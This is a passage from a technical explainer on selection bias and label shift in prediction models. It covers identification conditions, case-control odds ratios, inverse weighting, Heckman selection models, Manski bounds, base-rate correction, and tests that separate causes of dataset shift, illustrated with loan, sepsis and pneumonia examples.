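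The "if" half follows from the selection formula, since independence makes the fraction equal to 1. The "only if" half is harder to prove. Bareinboim and colleagues show that for every graph that fails the test, two populations can have identical selected data but different risks. No calculation from the selected data, even one that uses other variables, can therefore undo a filter that depends on the outcome.

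In one population, X and Y are independent fair coins, and the data include 90% of the cases with Y = 1 and 30% of those with Y = 0. In the data, Y = 1 in 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3) = 75% of cases, at both values of X. In another population, X is still a fair coin independent of Y, but Y = 1 in 75% of cases, and every case is equally likely to be included. The two data sets have the same distribution, so a researcher couldn't tell from any amount of such data whether the population risk is 50% or 75%.

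The test can fail even when neither X nor Y influences inclusion. Suppose that living in a city and having wealthy parents each make a university degree more likely, that parental wealth also raises income, and that a survey reaches mostly city people, regardless of their degree or income. City people depend less on wealthy parents to get a degree, so city graduates tend to come from poorer families and earn less than other graduates. The survey therefore understates what graduates earn.

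The theorem takes the graph as given and assumes nothing about the shape of the relationships. Assuming a shape makes identification possible in some of the cases the theorem rules out. *Towards a holistic understanding of Selection Bias for Causal Effect Identification* (2026) studies the average effect of a treatment, and constructs two populations with identical selected data but different effects. It then shows that the effect is identifiable under a sharp cut-off if the logarithms of the probability densities are polynomials, apart from a constant, because a polynomial known over any interval is known everywhere. Assuming polynomials is a large assumption about the people who are not in the data.

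Outside data can take the place of such assumptions. Suppose that a set of variables C satisfies three conditions. The selected data record C alongside X and Y, an unfiltered source records C alongside X, and S is independent of Y given C and X. Then

P(Y|X) = Σ_c P(Y|X,c,S=1) P(c|X)

The first factor comes from the selected data and the second from the unfiltered source. In the loan example C is spending. The loan book gives default rates of 10% and 50% for the two spending groups, and the application forms show that half of low-income applicants have erratic spending, so the default rate among low-income applicants is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.30. In the survey example C could be parental wealth, if a census records it together with degrees. C only has to block every path between inclusion and the outcome, so it need not include the direct causes of inclusion.

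### Why the odds ratio can survive

Selecting people by outcome can distort every estimated risk and still leave the odds ratio unchanged. Epidemiologists rely on this in case-control studies, which recruit people with a disease and compare them with a sample of people without it.

In an invented population of 100,000, 20,000 people are exposed to some chemical, and 200 of them (1%) have a rare disease. Of the 80,000 unexposed people, 160 (0.2%) have it. A study recruits all 360 patients and 1% of the healthy people, so it contains 200 exposed patients, 198 exposed healthy people, 160 unexposed patients and 798 unexposed healthy people. The apparent risks are 50% and 17%, far above the true values, and their ratio is 3 instead of 5. But the odds ratio, which divides the odds of disease among the exposed by the odds among the unexposed, is 5.04 in both the population and the study.

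This follows from the odds form of the selection formula. The filter multiplies the odds in both groups by the same inclusion ratio, here 1/0.01 = 100, and the 100 cancels when we divide one group's odds by the other's. In the marker example, where the training team kept every diseased patient and a quarter of the healthy ones, this ratio was 4 at both marker levels.

Multiplying every patient's odds by the same number also preserves their order, so a model trained on such data ranks patients correctly by risk, although its probabilities are wrong. The correct probabilities can be recovered if the disease's frequency in the population is known. P(X|Y) is correct in the study because selection doesn't depend on exposure among people with the same outcome. Bayes' rule combines it with the true frequency of 0.36% to recover the original probabilities of 1% and 0.2%. Bareinboim and colleagues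 include this method in their results on using outside data.

The cancellation fails if the inclusion ratio differs between the groups. If healthy people are twice as likely to volunteer when they are exposed, the study includes 396 exposed healthy people instead of 198, and the odds ratio drops to 2.5.

### Filtered training data, filtered patients and missing outcomes

People often use "selection bias" for three situations that require different responses.

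In the simplest case, selection filters the training data, but the model is used on everyone. Butler and colleagues give the example of a model trained on hospital admissions and used in primary care, where patients are usually at an earlier stage of disease. They also mention healthy-user bias, where people who look after their health are over-represented in the data, and access bias, where barriers to care keep some groups out. Suppose 5% of patients who see a family doctor about chest pain have heart disease, and the doctor refers 90% of those and 20% of the others, based on signs that are not in the model's data. Of 1,000 patients, the hospital sees 45 with heart disease and 190 without, a risk of 19%. A model trained at the hospital would predict a 19% risk for the family doctor's patients, whose actual risk is 5%.

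The filter can also determine which patients the model is used on. A model trained in family practices and moved to the hospital would predict 5% when the correct probability is 19%. The hospital should recalibrate the model on its own patients rather than try to undo the selection, because P(Y|X,S=1) is exactly what it needs. If the filter affects only which records come back to the team, as with the specialist clinic in the marker example, the team should correct for the selection rather than recalibrate on those records. The model may be right about the people it is used on, even though it looks wrong in the monitoring data.

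In the remaining situation, the inputs are recorded for everyone, but somebody's decision determines whether the outcome is observed. Researchers call these outcomes selective labels. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains them with bail. A risk model is supposed to predict whether a defendant would miss a court date or commit a crime before trial, but neither can be observed if the judge detains the defendant. Similarly, when doctors withdraw a patient's life support, nobody can observe whether the patient would have recovered. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) therefore evaluates predictions of neurological recovery with ordinary accuracy measures for patients whose outcome is certain and, for the other patients, with experts' guesses about what would have happened.

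With selective labels, unlike with a plain filter, we know the inputs of the missing cases. The usual problem is that the decision-maker, such as a judge or loan officer, may have seen things that the data do not contain, and then the inclusion ratio differs from 1 in an unknown way. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives only a range of answers for that case. To get a single answer, it assumes that outcomes are missing at random given the recorded inputs and that every kind of case has some chance of being observed.

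The model itself may also decide who gets into the data. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) describes a lender that scores each applicant, accepts those above a threshold and sees repayment only for them. The naive way to retrain is to use only the accepted applicants. Because the score depends only on recorded inputs, this is selection on X, and the learned risks are right for the kinds of people the lender accepts. The lender has no repayment data for the kinds it rejects, so if an early version of the model wrongly rejected a group of reliable borrowers, retraining on the lender's own data would never correct the mistake.

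### Weighting by inclusion rates

When the inclusion rates are known, as in a survey with a planned design, we can correct for selection by weighting each case by the inverse of its chance of being included. In the loan example, the rates are 80% for steady spenders and 20% for erratic ones, so the weights are 1.25 and 5. The 40 steady defaulters then count as 50 and the 50 erratic defaulters as 250. The total is 300 defaults among 1,000 weighted applicants, which matches the true rate of 30%.

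As the heart-monitor example showed, weights that depend only on the model's inputs cannot change P(Y|X). *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura and Hino, 2024) defines sample selection bias by the probability of inclusion given the inputs. Weights based on that probability correct the mix of inputs but would not change the bank's 18%.

Weighting assumes that the rates are right and that none of them is zero. Most teams have to estimate the rates, and *Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory* (Cortes, Mohri and colleagues, 2008) analyses how errors in the estimates affect the trained model. If the bank believed it had accepted 10% of erratic spenders when it had accepted 20%, it would give them a weight of 10 and estimate the risk at 37%. Small rates make the estimate unstable even when they are exactly right. If the bank had lent to only 10 of the 500 erratic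 spenders, each would stand for 50 people, and one default more or less among them would move the overall estimate by five percentage points. Kimura and Hino also report that errors can become excessively large when selection is strong. Bjelac, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic debiased machine learning and sensitivity analysis for sample selection models*, avoid dividing by small estimated rates by training a forest to learn the weights directly, which was more stable in their simulations. This cannot help when the rate is zero, because the data include nobody from that group to weight.

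### Regression with outside data

The formula with C also works with continuous variables and ordinary regression software. Boeken and colleagues (2023), in *Correcting for Selection Bias and Missing Response in Regression using Privileged Information*, propose a method called repeated regression:

1. Fit a model of Y from X and C on the selected cases.
2. Use it to predict Y for everyone in the unfiltered data, which contain X and C but not Y.
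3. Fit a second model of those predictions from X alone.

For the bank, step 1 estimates default rates of 10% and 50%, step 2 assigns one of them to each applicant, and step 3 averages them at each income to get 30%. Hafer and Marx report that this method clearly outperformed the weighting method that Boeken and colleagues also tried. Hafer and Marx's own linear version has a lower variance, and they extend it to hidden common causes of X and Y.

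C has to capture everything that links inclusion to the outcome. Suppose the loan officer also interviews the erratic spenders and lends to the 100 with the best explanations, of whom 30 default instead of 50. Step 1 then gives a default rate of 30% for erratic spenders, and the final estimate is 20%, although the true rate is still 30%. Weighting by spending gives the same wrong answer. The loan book and the application forms would not reveal the error, because the applicants who would show it never got a loan.

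### Selection models

Economists have tried to correct even for what the officer saw. Their best-known tool is the two-step estimator that James Heckman published in 1979, originally for problems such as estimating wages, which are observed only for people who have jobs. It assumes that each person has a hidden, normally distributed score and gets into the data if that score is high enough given their measured characteristics.

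The first step uses everyone, included or not, to estimate each person's chance of inclusion. That chance determines the average hidden score of similar people who were included. With an 80% chance of inclusion, the average is 0.35 standard deviations above the population's. With a 20% chance it is 1.40 above, because only people with high scores are included when the chance is that low. The second step fits the outcome on the included cases, with this average as an extra input. The coefficient on this input measures how strongly the hidden score is related to the outcome, and if the assumptions hold, the other coefficients are free of selection bias.

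Correcting for selection bias can change conclusions a great deal. Winship and Mare recount research by Manski and Wise on whether scores in the SAT, a US university admissions test, predict graduation. Studies within colleges find that they barely predict it. But students apply, get admitted and choose a college partly for reasons researchers can't see, so a student with a low score at a demanding college probably has some other strength. An analysis that modelled those stages together with graduation found the SAT score was a strong predictor.

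Heckman's method requires assumptions about people who are not in the data. Bareinboim and colleagues point out that it relies on linear relationships and normal distributions. If the hidden score has some other distribution, 0.35 and 1.40 are wrong. The method also works poorly without a variable that affects inclusion but not the outcome, such as (perhaps) the distance to the nearest branch of the bank. Without one, the extra input is a smooth function of the other inputs, and its effect is hard to separate from theirs. Winship and Mare conclude that the results may be sensitive to the assumptions about selection, and advise researchers to state those assumptions and report results from several methods together.

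### Bounds when the rule is unknown

Even when the inclusion rule is unknown, the data limit how high or low the true risk can be. The bank issued 500 loans to low-income applicants and saw 90 defaults. The 500 people it refused would have added between 0 and 500 more, so the true risk among all 1,000 applicants is between 9% and 59%. These bounds, in the style of the economist Charles Manski, require no assumption about why the bank refused anyone, and the gap between them always equals the share of outcomes that are missing. Assuming that refused applicants are at least as risky as accepted ones narrows the range to between 18% and 59%.

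Observing more outcomes also narrows the ranges, especially if the cases are chosen at random. If the bank lent to 100 randomly chosen applicants among those it would normally refuse, about 42 would default, and the results would give the overall risk to within about five percentage points either way. But the bank would have to accept those defaults, and a judge may be unwilling to release defendants at random. *Hidden Tails* (2026) calculates sharp ranges for tail risk, meaning the average loss in the worst cases, and ranks the outcomes worth revealing by how much uncertainty each would remove per unit of cost.

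A middle course is to limit how strong the unseen factor can be. Bjelac and colleagues study the average effect of a treatment when outcomes are missing. They show that the bias cannot exceed a scale estimated from the data multiplied by the strengths of the unseen factor's influence on the outcome and on inclusion. A factor that strongly affects who is in the data therefore causes no bias if it has no influence on the outcome. Researchers must supply the two strengths, but they can judge what is plausible by comparing the unseen factor with measured variables such as education. On US census survey data about wages, correcting for missing wage reports gave a larger gap between men and women than a standard method that ignored them. Only an implausibly strong unseen factor would have overturned the result. The analysis assumes that the unseen factor is unrelated to gender once the measured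 variables are known, which is debatable for wages.

### A bound for medical models

*A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models* (Liu, Wang and Altman, June 2026) gives a method for estimating how large a model's average error could be in a target population. The method addresses a common situation, in which a team has the model and the selected data that trained it but only partial information about the target population, such as a census.

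The method assumes that some variables U, such as income and disability, drive inclusion S, and that S is independent of the inputs and outcome once U is known. Full target data exist for only some of these variables. For the others, only the target's averages and variances are available. The bound multiplies each case's error by two numbers. The first is the usual weight for the variables with full data. The second is how common this kind of case would be at whichever value of the remaining variables makes it most common, divided by how common it is in the selected data.

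In the loan example with spending as the remaining driver, defaults are most common among erratic spenders, so the multiplier is 0.50/0.18 = 2.8 and the bound on the default rate is 50%. This bound holds but is well above the true rate of 30%. For errors in general the bound can be looser still, because it uses the worst rate for defaults and the worst rate for repayments separately. It assumes a default rate of 50% (as among erratic spenders) and a repayment rate of 90% (as among steady ones), which no population could have at once.

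The method finds the remaining drivers by searching for variables that must influence inclusion for the weighted data to match the target's averages. Liu and colleagues tested it on 255,612 participants in All of Us, a US research programme that collects health data. They simulated selection by factors such as income and insurance, and predicted health outcomes such as diabetes from up to 41 yes-or-no inputs. They also tested it on fully synthetic data.

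| Method | Valid, All of Us | Valid, synthetic | Average error of the estimate, All of Us |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper bound | 97% | 90% | +0.06 |
| Weighting by the known drivers | 82% | 29% | −0.01 |
| Raking (matching table totals) | 79% | 50% | −0.01 |
| Entropy balancing (matching averages and variances) | 74% | 50% | −0.01 |

A result counts as valid if it is no more than a small tolerance below the true loss. This criterion favours the bound, which is designed to lie above the true loss, while the other methods are designed to estimate it. Such estimates should fall below the true loss about half the time, and the last column shows that the other three methods were closer to it on average. The case for the bound is that it errs on the safe side, and by modest amounts. In 95% of the All of Us results it overshot by no more than 0.17 in log loss, a measure that penalises confident wrong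 predictions. Liu and colleagues also chose tasks in which selection did substantial damage, so the figures don't measure how often such damage occurs.

In a more realistic test, they treated MIMIC-IV, the records of more than 200,000 emergency patients at one Boston hospital, as the selected data and All of Us as the target. For hypertension and type 2 diabetes, where the target contains the outcomes, the bound closely matched the true loss of performance. For deaths in hospital, the target had no outcomes, so the predicted gap could be checked only against earlier studies, which found that such models perform poorly in new settings. All of Us is also a sample of volunteers, so even the "true" loss was measured on selected data.

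If selection is strong or the sample is small, some kinds of people in the target population are missing from the data, and the method's bound then underestimates the loss. Liu and colleagues provide checks for this, but the check on the independence assumption depends on having found the right drivers.

### New patients and missing labels at once

Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, also published in June, take on a different combination. A model's developers have labels for only some patients at the source hospital, and the new hospital has a different mix of patients and no labels. They show that the model's average loss at the new hospital equals a weighted average over the source hospital's patients:

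loss at the new hospital = average of [P_new(X)/P_source(X)] × [D/P(D=1|X)] × loss

D is 1 if the patient has a label and 0 otherwise. If a kind of patient is twice as common at the new hospital as at the old one, and the old hospital tested half of them, each labelled patient of that kind counts four times.

In practice, their estimator combines the weights with a model that predicts the loss from X. It averages the model's predictions over the new hospital's patients and uses the weighted labelled cases only to correct the predictions' errors. The remaining bias depends on the product of the errors in the weights and in the model, so if each is off by 10%, the result is off by something like 1%.

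The tests use eICU, a database of more than 200,000 admissions to US intensive care units. The model comes from hospital 208, whose patients are close to average, and the targets are hospital 443 (younger, with more African American patients), hospital 199 (more white patients) and hospital 283 (older). Ulichney and Coston used real patients but simulated the outcomes and labels, so they could compare estimates with the truth as labels became scarcer for older patients. Their method had the least bias at all three hospitals. A method that corrected only for the patient mix grew more biased as labelling depended more on age, and one that corrected only for missing labels was biased wherever the mix differed. Their method's advantage in total error was smaller. The patient-mix method did about as well at hospital 443, as did the missing-label method at 199, and at 283 the uncertainty was too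 wide to tell which method was best.

They then used real laboratory results, where the label exists only if a clinician ordered the test. The labels were markers of heart strain and of heart or muscle damage in the first 24 hours, and low blood oxygen in the first 12. The methods often disagreed. For heart strain at hospitals 443 and 199, the uncorrected estimate and the one corrected only for missing labels were well below the combined estimate. No one knows which is right, because untested patients have no result.

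The main assumption also looks weakest in this experiment. The formula requires that among patients with the same recorded inputs, those who had the test are no sicker than those who did not. But clinicians order a heart test when they suspect heart trouble, and the inputs, which are demographics, admission details and the type of unit, don't include that suspicion. Ulichney and Coston simulated such a hidden factor, and every method became more biased as the factor grew stronger, although theirs tolerated mild cases. The formula also requires P(Y|X) to be the same across the hospitals, and every method became more biased when it differed.

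## Changed base rates: when the inputs are effects of the outcome

A model can become less accurate even if the equipment, definitions and records stay the same. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the example of a model that detects pneumonia from chest X-rays. In its training data, 0.1% of patients have the disease. For months the model flags about 0.1% of new patients, and then one week in January it flags 5%. The model is the same, so the mix of X-rays must have changed. Lipton and colleagues suspect that the true rate is above 5%, because a model trained when pneumonia was rare will underestimate it in doubtful cases.

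Pneumonia causes the shadows on the X-ray, so this model predicts a cause from its effect. If an outbreak is the only change, pneumonia looks the same on an X-ray as it did in August, so P(X|Y) is unchanged.

### The odds multiplier

Write Bayes' rule for the sick and for the healthy at the same input x, and divide one by the other. P(x) cancels:

P(Y=1|x) / P(Y=0|x) = [P(x|Y=1) / P(x|Y=0)] × [P(Y=1) / P(Y=0)]

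The first bracket depends only on P(X|Y). If the base rate moves from p to q and P(X|Y) stays fixed, that bracket is the same in both environments, and dividing the new odds by the old ones leaves

new odds at x = m × old odds at x, where m = [q/(1 − q)] / [p/(1 − p)]

Because m does not depend on x, every patient's odds of sepsis change by the same factor. In the heart-rate table, doubling the rate of sepsis to 20% gives m = 2.25. This raises the risk from 31% to 50% for patients with a fast heart rate and from 2.7% to 5.9% for those with a normal heart rate.

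The probabilities change by different amounts. With m = 2.25, a risk of 1% becomes 2.2%, 50% becomes 69%, and 99% becomes 99.6%. The ranking of patients by risk stays the same, so a team that checks only the model's AUROC will not notice the problem. On the log-odds scale, the correction adds the constant log m, so a logistic regression needs only a new intercept.

### Is this a separate cause?

This shift can also count as a changed mechanism or as the extreme case of a moving confounder. If U = Y in the mixture formula, then P(Y|x,u) is always 0 or 1, P(x|u) becomes P(x|y), and P(u) becomes the base rate, so the variable whose frequency changes is the outcome.

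Treating changed base rates as a separate category has a practical benefit. August's pneumonia X-rays look the same to a radiologist as January's, yet the model's predictions are wrong for nearly everyone. A team that looked for a new scanner, guideline or hidden disease to explain the errors would waste its time.

A shift counts as a changed base rate only if whatever changed the base rate affects the inputs only through the outcome. Suppose a winter virus causes pneumonia and also makes people without pneumonia cough. For a model that uses coughing as an input, the virus is a common cause of X and Y, and a single multiplier no longer corrects the model's predictions. The same winter may still be a pure base-rate shift for a model that uses only X-rays, provided that the virus doesn't change the X-rays of people without pneumonia.

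The multiplier also depends on the causal direction. If more people in a state start to receive food stamps, either more of them are poor or the state has raised its income limit. In the first case P(food stamps|income) is unchanged, and in the second it changes only for people between the old limit and the new one. Multiplying everyone's odds by the same factor would be wrong in both cases. As Schölkopf and colleagues point out, when X causes Y, knowing the new P(Y) isn't enough to decide whether P(X) or P(Y|X) has changed.

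Filtering on the outcome alone has the same effect as changing the base rate, as Castro and colleagues observed. If we keep all 100 septic patients in the heart-rate table and four-ninths of the other 900, the fast row has 80 septic patients and 80 others, and the normal row has 20 and 320. The risks are again 50% and 5.9%. The inclusion ratio is 1/(4/9) = 2.25, which equals m, and it is the same in both rows because the filter doesn't depend on heart rate.

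### Correcting the odds when the new base rate is known

Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, start from classifiers trained on case-control data and correct their outputs without refitting them. For two classes the procedure is:

1. Find p, the outcome's share of the training data, and q, its share among the people the model will serve.
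2. Compute m.
3. Convert each predicted probability to odds, multiply by m, and convert back.

With more classes, multiply the probability of each class y by w(y) = P_new(y)/P_old(y), then rescale so that the results add up to 1.

The correction can be large. If half the training cases had the disease and 1% of the population does, m is 1/99, and a prediction of 90% becomes 8.3%. The p in step 1 has to be the share in the data the model learned from, after any class balancing.

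Another option is to rebalance the training data and refit the model. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* gives a theorem for choosing the new proportions, but also argues that rebalancing has little effect on the classifiers that standard Bayesian and decision-tree methods produce. Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020) add in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* that weighted retraining may be problematic for neural networks with very many parameters. Correcting the model's outputs avoids both problems.

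The correction also matters for decisions. A doctor who treats patients above a 60% risk can either correct the probabilities and keep that threshold, or leave the probabilities alone and lower the threshold to 40%, which is equivalent when m = 2.25. Doing both would apply the correction twice.

*Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) covers 30 medical image classification tasks and finds that prevalence shifts cause problems with calibration, decision rules and reported scores. In the paper's example, a classifier detects 80% of malignant cases and correctly clears 90% of benign ones. Its Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for guessing, is 0.70 when half the cases are malignant and 0.56 when a tenth are, even though the detection and clearance rates are the same.

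### Estimating the new base rate without labels

In January the pneumonia team doesn't know q. Lipton and colleagues estimate it from the model's own predictions. Those predictions depend on the disease only through the X-ray, so if P(X|Y) is unchanged, the model still flags the same share of pneumonia patients (its sensitivity) and the same share of everyone else (its false-positive rate). Therefore

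flag rate = sensitivity × q + false-positive rate × (1 − q)

q = (flag rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

Suppose the model detects 60% of pneumonia cases in the August data. Since it flagged 0.1% of patients when 0.1% were ill, its false-positive rate must be 0.04%. The estimated share of patients with pneumonia in January is then (5 − 0.04)/(60 − 0.04) = 8.3%, above the 5% that the model flagged. This makes the multiplier m about 90, so a patient with a model score of 2% has a risk of about 65%.

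For any number of classes, let C be the confusion matrix, whose entry in row i and column j is the share of the old cases that the model assigns to class i and that truly belong to class j. Let μ be the list of shares of the new cases that the model assigns to each class. Then

w = C⁻¹ μ

and each w(j), multiplied by the old frequency of class j, gives the new one. The team needs labelled cases from the old environment and only unlabelled ones from the new. The model can be biased or inaccurate, because C records its mistakes. Lipton and colleagues learned after submitting their paper that epidemiologists had published an antecedent of the estimator in 1966.

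C has an inverse if no column is a weighted sum of the others. With two classes, the sensitivity must differ from the false-positive rate. With three, the failure can be less obvious. For example, a model might always recognise bacterial and viral pneumonia, but call half of all fungal cases bacterial and the other half viral. A hundred extra fungal cases would then produce the same predictions as fifty extra bacterial and fifty extra viral ones, so the team could not tell from the predictions which it had. C plays the same role as the table of fever rates in the infection example, but here the team can measure it because the old data include Y.

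A more common failure occurs when the outcome is rare. A model that flags only risks above 50% may never flag a disease that affects one patient in a thousand, in which case C has a row of zeros and can't be inverted. Lipton and colleagues suggest using the predicted probabilities instead of yes-or-no flags in such cases.

Even an invertible matrix may be hard to estimate. Among 10,000 August patients, only about ten have pneumonia, so a measured sensitivity of 60% comes from detecting six of the ten. The true sensitivity could easily be 40% or 80%, and using those values would change the January estimate to 12.4% or 6.2%. Lipton and colleagues prove that the error shrinks as both samples grow, and that their bound on the error gets larger as C gets closer to having no inverse.

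The main alternative is maximum likelihood. To compute the estimate, Saerens and colleagues start with the old base rate, correct every new patient's probability, and average the corrected probabilities to get a new base rate. They repeat this with each new rate until it settles. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) still describes this and the confusion matrix as the two dominant approaches, although its own method beat the repeated correction on two standard image data sets.

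Maximum likelihood uses the model's full probabilities, which contain more information than its flags, and its mean squared error was two to ten times lower in the experiments of Garg and colleagues. But the model must be calibrated, meaning that 30% of the patients with a predicted risk of 30% have the disease. A model trained on equal numbers of sick and healthy people might classify 80% of each group correctly but always report 95% certainty. At a hospital where 20% of patients are sick, the repeated correction would then settle at 30%. Garg and colleagues prove that the estimate converges on the true rate if the model is calibrated and its confusion matrix is invertible. Neural networks are usually poorly calibrated after training, so teams first recalibrate them on held-out data.

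Neither method can detect that the new site uses different classes. *Label-Space Mismatch Distorts Cross-Cohort Evaluation in Breast Cancer Molecular Subtyping* (2026) tested procedures for estimating base rates when one class could not occur under the new site's labelling standard. The procedures did not reveal this, so the correction had to come from the site's documentation.

### When the effects change too

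P(X|Y) does not always stay fixed when the base rate changes. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* advises treating sensitivity and specificity as stable, but notes that they may sometimes vary with prevalence. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* shows that this variation can be large. Doctors often diagnose a disease when a continuous quantity such as blood sugar passes a cut-off. In a population with lower values, fewer people pass the cut-off, and those who do tend to be closer to it, where a test misses them more easily. In one scenario, shifting the prevalence this way changed sensitivity and specificity by 30% and the likelihood ratios (the first bracket in the odds formula) tenfold. In such cases, the base rate and P(X|Y) change together, so a single multiplier is only an approximation.

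An equipment change can be worse, because it may raise the estimated base rate as an outbreak would. The second hospital's heart monitor reads a few beats high and records 445 of 1,000 patients as fast. In the old data, 80% of septic patients and 20% of the others had fast readings, so the formula estimates a sepsis rate of q = (0.445 − 0.2)/(0.8 − 0.2) = 41%, when the true rate is still 10%. The correction then raises the predicted risk for a patient with a fast reading from 31% to 73%, much further from the actual risk of 19%.

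The opposite mistake is to correct for a new scanner when the prevalence has changed. *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* (Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that aligns a model's scores on a new scanner with its scores on the old one, percentile by percentile. For one new mammography scanner, this raised Youden's index (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) from 0.295 to 0.651 without any labels. On two others the index hardly changed, though the intended balance between sensitivity and specificity was largely restored. Roschewitz and colleagues stress that the method assumes roughly the same prevalence on both scanners. Used on the pneumonia model in January, it would lower the flag rate from 5% back to 0.1% and hide the outbreak. It also cannot help when a scanner makes sick and healthy patients harder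 to tell apart. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) found substantial drops in AUROC after real changes of mammography scanner.

So a change in the model's scores can justify two opposite corrections. Labelled cases from both hospitals can show that the base-rate correction is wrong. Among patients without sepsis, 20% have a fast reading at the first hospital and 40% at the second, and about a hundred such patients from each hospital would usually be enough to reveal the difference. The difference among septic patients, 80% at the first hospital and 85% at the second, would be much harder to detect.

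With many inputs, the shuffling test of Maia Polo and colleagues makes the same comparison. Its false alarm rate stays below the chosen limit when the outcome is categorical. Their test for P(Y|X) has only an approximate guarantee, because it relies on a fitted model of that relationship. If labels from the new hospital are scarce, they suggest training a classifier on unlabelled cases to tell the two hospitals apart, then using its output as a one-number summary of X.

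Unlabelled data can sometimes reveal the problem too, if X is rich enough. When X is only a fast or normal reading, any share of fast readings between 20% and 80% fits some base rate. Images allow a stricter test, because under a pure base-rate shift the new images must look like a mixture of the old healthy and old diseased ones. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) applies this test by estimating the new prevalence, resampling the old images to match it, and comparing the two sets again. If a difference remains, the images themselves have changed. On X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs, with shifts created by resampling, the method correctly identified 85% of prevalence shifts from 500 test images and 95% from 1,000. When prevalence and image characteristics changed together, it recognised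 both in 85% of tests with 1,000 images.

When the base rate and P(X|Y) both change, the new P(X|Y) cannot in general be recovered from unlabelled data without further conditions, as Zhang, Gong and Schölkopf explain in *Multi-Source Domain Adaptation*. One such condition is that each class's measurements have only been shifted or rescaled. A monitor that adds the same few beats to every reading meets this condition, so a team with the full heart rates, rather than just "fast" and "normal", could in principle estimate the offset and the new sepsis rate together. Zhang and colleagues consider the condition too restrictive for many problems. With several labelled environments, they instead assume that each class's distribution in the new environment is a mixture of that class's distributions in the old ones, and then choose the mixture and the base rates that best reproduce the new inputs.

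## Evidence that can separate the causes

Tables of X and Y from two hospitals can fit a changed mechanism, a moving confounder or selection equally well, and a bigger study of the same kind would not distinguish them. Spirtes, Meek and Richardson (1995), in *Causal Inference in the Presence of Latent Variables and Selection Bias*, explain why with two measured variables, A and B, that are associated in a sample. A may cause B, or B may cause A. A hidden variable may cause both, or both may influence who enters the sample. The association shows only that at least one of these links exists. A larger sample reduces chance error but not selection bias. Researchers who assume there are no hidden variables and no selection usually rely on background knowledge, because the data cannot generally confirm that assumption.

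### One study with more variables

A single study can sometimes separate the causes better if it measures more than two variables. Suppose A and B are unrelated to each other, but each is associated with C. A fourth variable, D, is associated with all three, but not with A or B among cases with the same value of C. Spirtes and colleagues show that C must then cause D, directly or through other variables, even if there are hidden variables and selection filters elsewhere.

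The reasoning relies on the collider effect from the coin tosses. If D caused C, or a hidden variable caused both, comparing cases with the same C would create an association between A and D. If C or D influenced who entered the data, that selection would create an association between A and B. Neither association appears in the data. So when C is a model's input and D is its outcome, this pattern rules out both a hidden common cause of the two and selection on the outcome.

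This requires suitable variables A and B, and enough data to distinguish an absent association from a weak one. The argument also assumes that no two influences cancel exactly. Cooper (1995), in *Causal Discovery from Data in the Presence of Selection Bias*, likewise found that observational data sometimes reveal selection. *Latent Variable Causal Discovery under Selection Bias* (2025) describes the rank of a table of covariances as another clue for linear models with normally distributed variables. For example, if a single hidden variable accounts for every association between two groups of measurements, the table of covariances between the groups has rank one.

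### Records, unfiltered samples and second measurements

A team can often find the cause with less work by asking how the data were collected. In the marker example, suppose the training hospital's archive has a written rule to keep every diseased patient and one healthy patient in four. Counting each healthy patient four times would then turn the training row into the deployment row exactly. If the rule had been to keep half of the healthy patients, counting each one twice would have given a risk of 0.67 at a high marker instead of 0.50, and some other cause would have to explain the remaining difference. This evidence is limited because many filters are undocumented, such as which patients decide to come in.

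An unfiltered sample helps even when nobody knows the selection rule. The team could test 100 patients chosen at random from everyone who came to the training hospital. If selection is the whole explanation, about 20 of them will have the disease, compared with about 50 under the other three explanations. The laboratory's log of marker results takes even less work to check, and it should show 32% high markers under selection and 50% otherwise. Even if the log and the records show the same share of high markers, the records may be incomplete, because a filter that keeps half of the patients at each marker level, mostly sick ones, distorts the risk at every level without changing that share.

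Measuring the same cases twice tests for a change in recording. In the heart-monitor example, the team could connect 200 patients to both hospitals' monitors at once. If the monitors caused the shift, about 148 patients would have a normal reading on the old monitor, and 37 of those would have a fast one on the new monitor. If the readings agreed, the team could rule out the monitors. To test for a change in how outcomes are recorded, the new hospital's staff could label some of the old hospital's cases. This requires a case that can still be measured, such as a stored X-ray but not last year's heart rate. It also can't detect the effect of a protective drug or an outbreak, because the two measurements would agree.

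### Experiments that set X

*Distinguishability of causal structures under latent confounding and selection* (Carey, Ansanelli and colleagues, 2025) works out how experiments can help tell selection from confounding. If you toss two fair coins and keep only the tosses in which they match, each coin is heads in half of the tosses you keep. If you then place the second coin tails up every time and apply the same filter, the first coin will be tails in every toss that remains. If a hidden common cause had made the coins match instead, placing the second coin by hand would have broken the link, and the first would still be heads half the time.

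| Why X and Y are associated | Setting X | Setting Y |
|---|---|---|
| X causes Y | Changes Y | Leaves X alone |
| Hidden common cause | Leaves Y alone | Leaves X alone |
| Selection on both | Changes Y among recorded cases | Changes X among recorded cases |

The bottom row applies only while the filter is in place. A trial that follows every participant has no filter, so setting X doesn't change Y, just as with a hidden common cause. But many trials do have a filter, and Cooper warns that randomised trials can suffer from selection bias too. In an extreme example from Carey and colleagues, only people with a bank account can have a phone line, so researchers who make some people go without an account and then survey them by phone will get no data about them. In a milder case, researchers assign half the participants to each value of X but the recorded groups are unequal, which shows that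 X affects who gets recorded.

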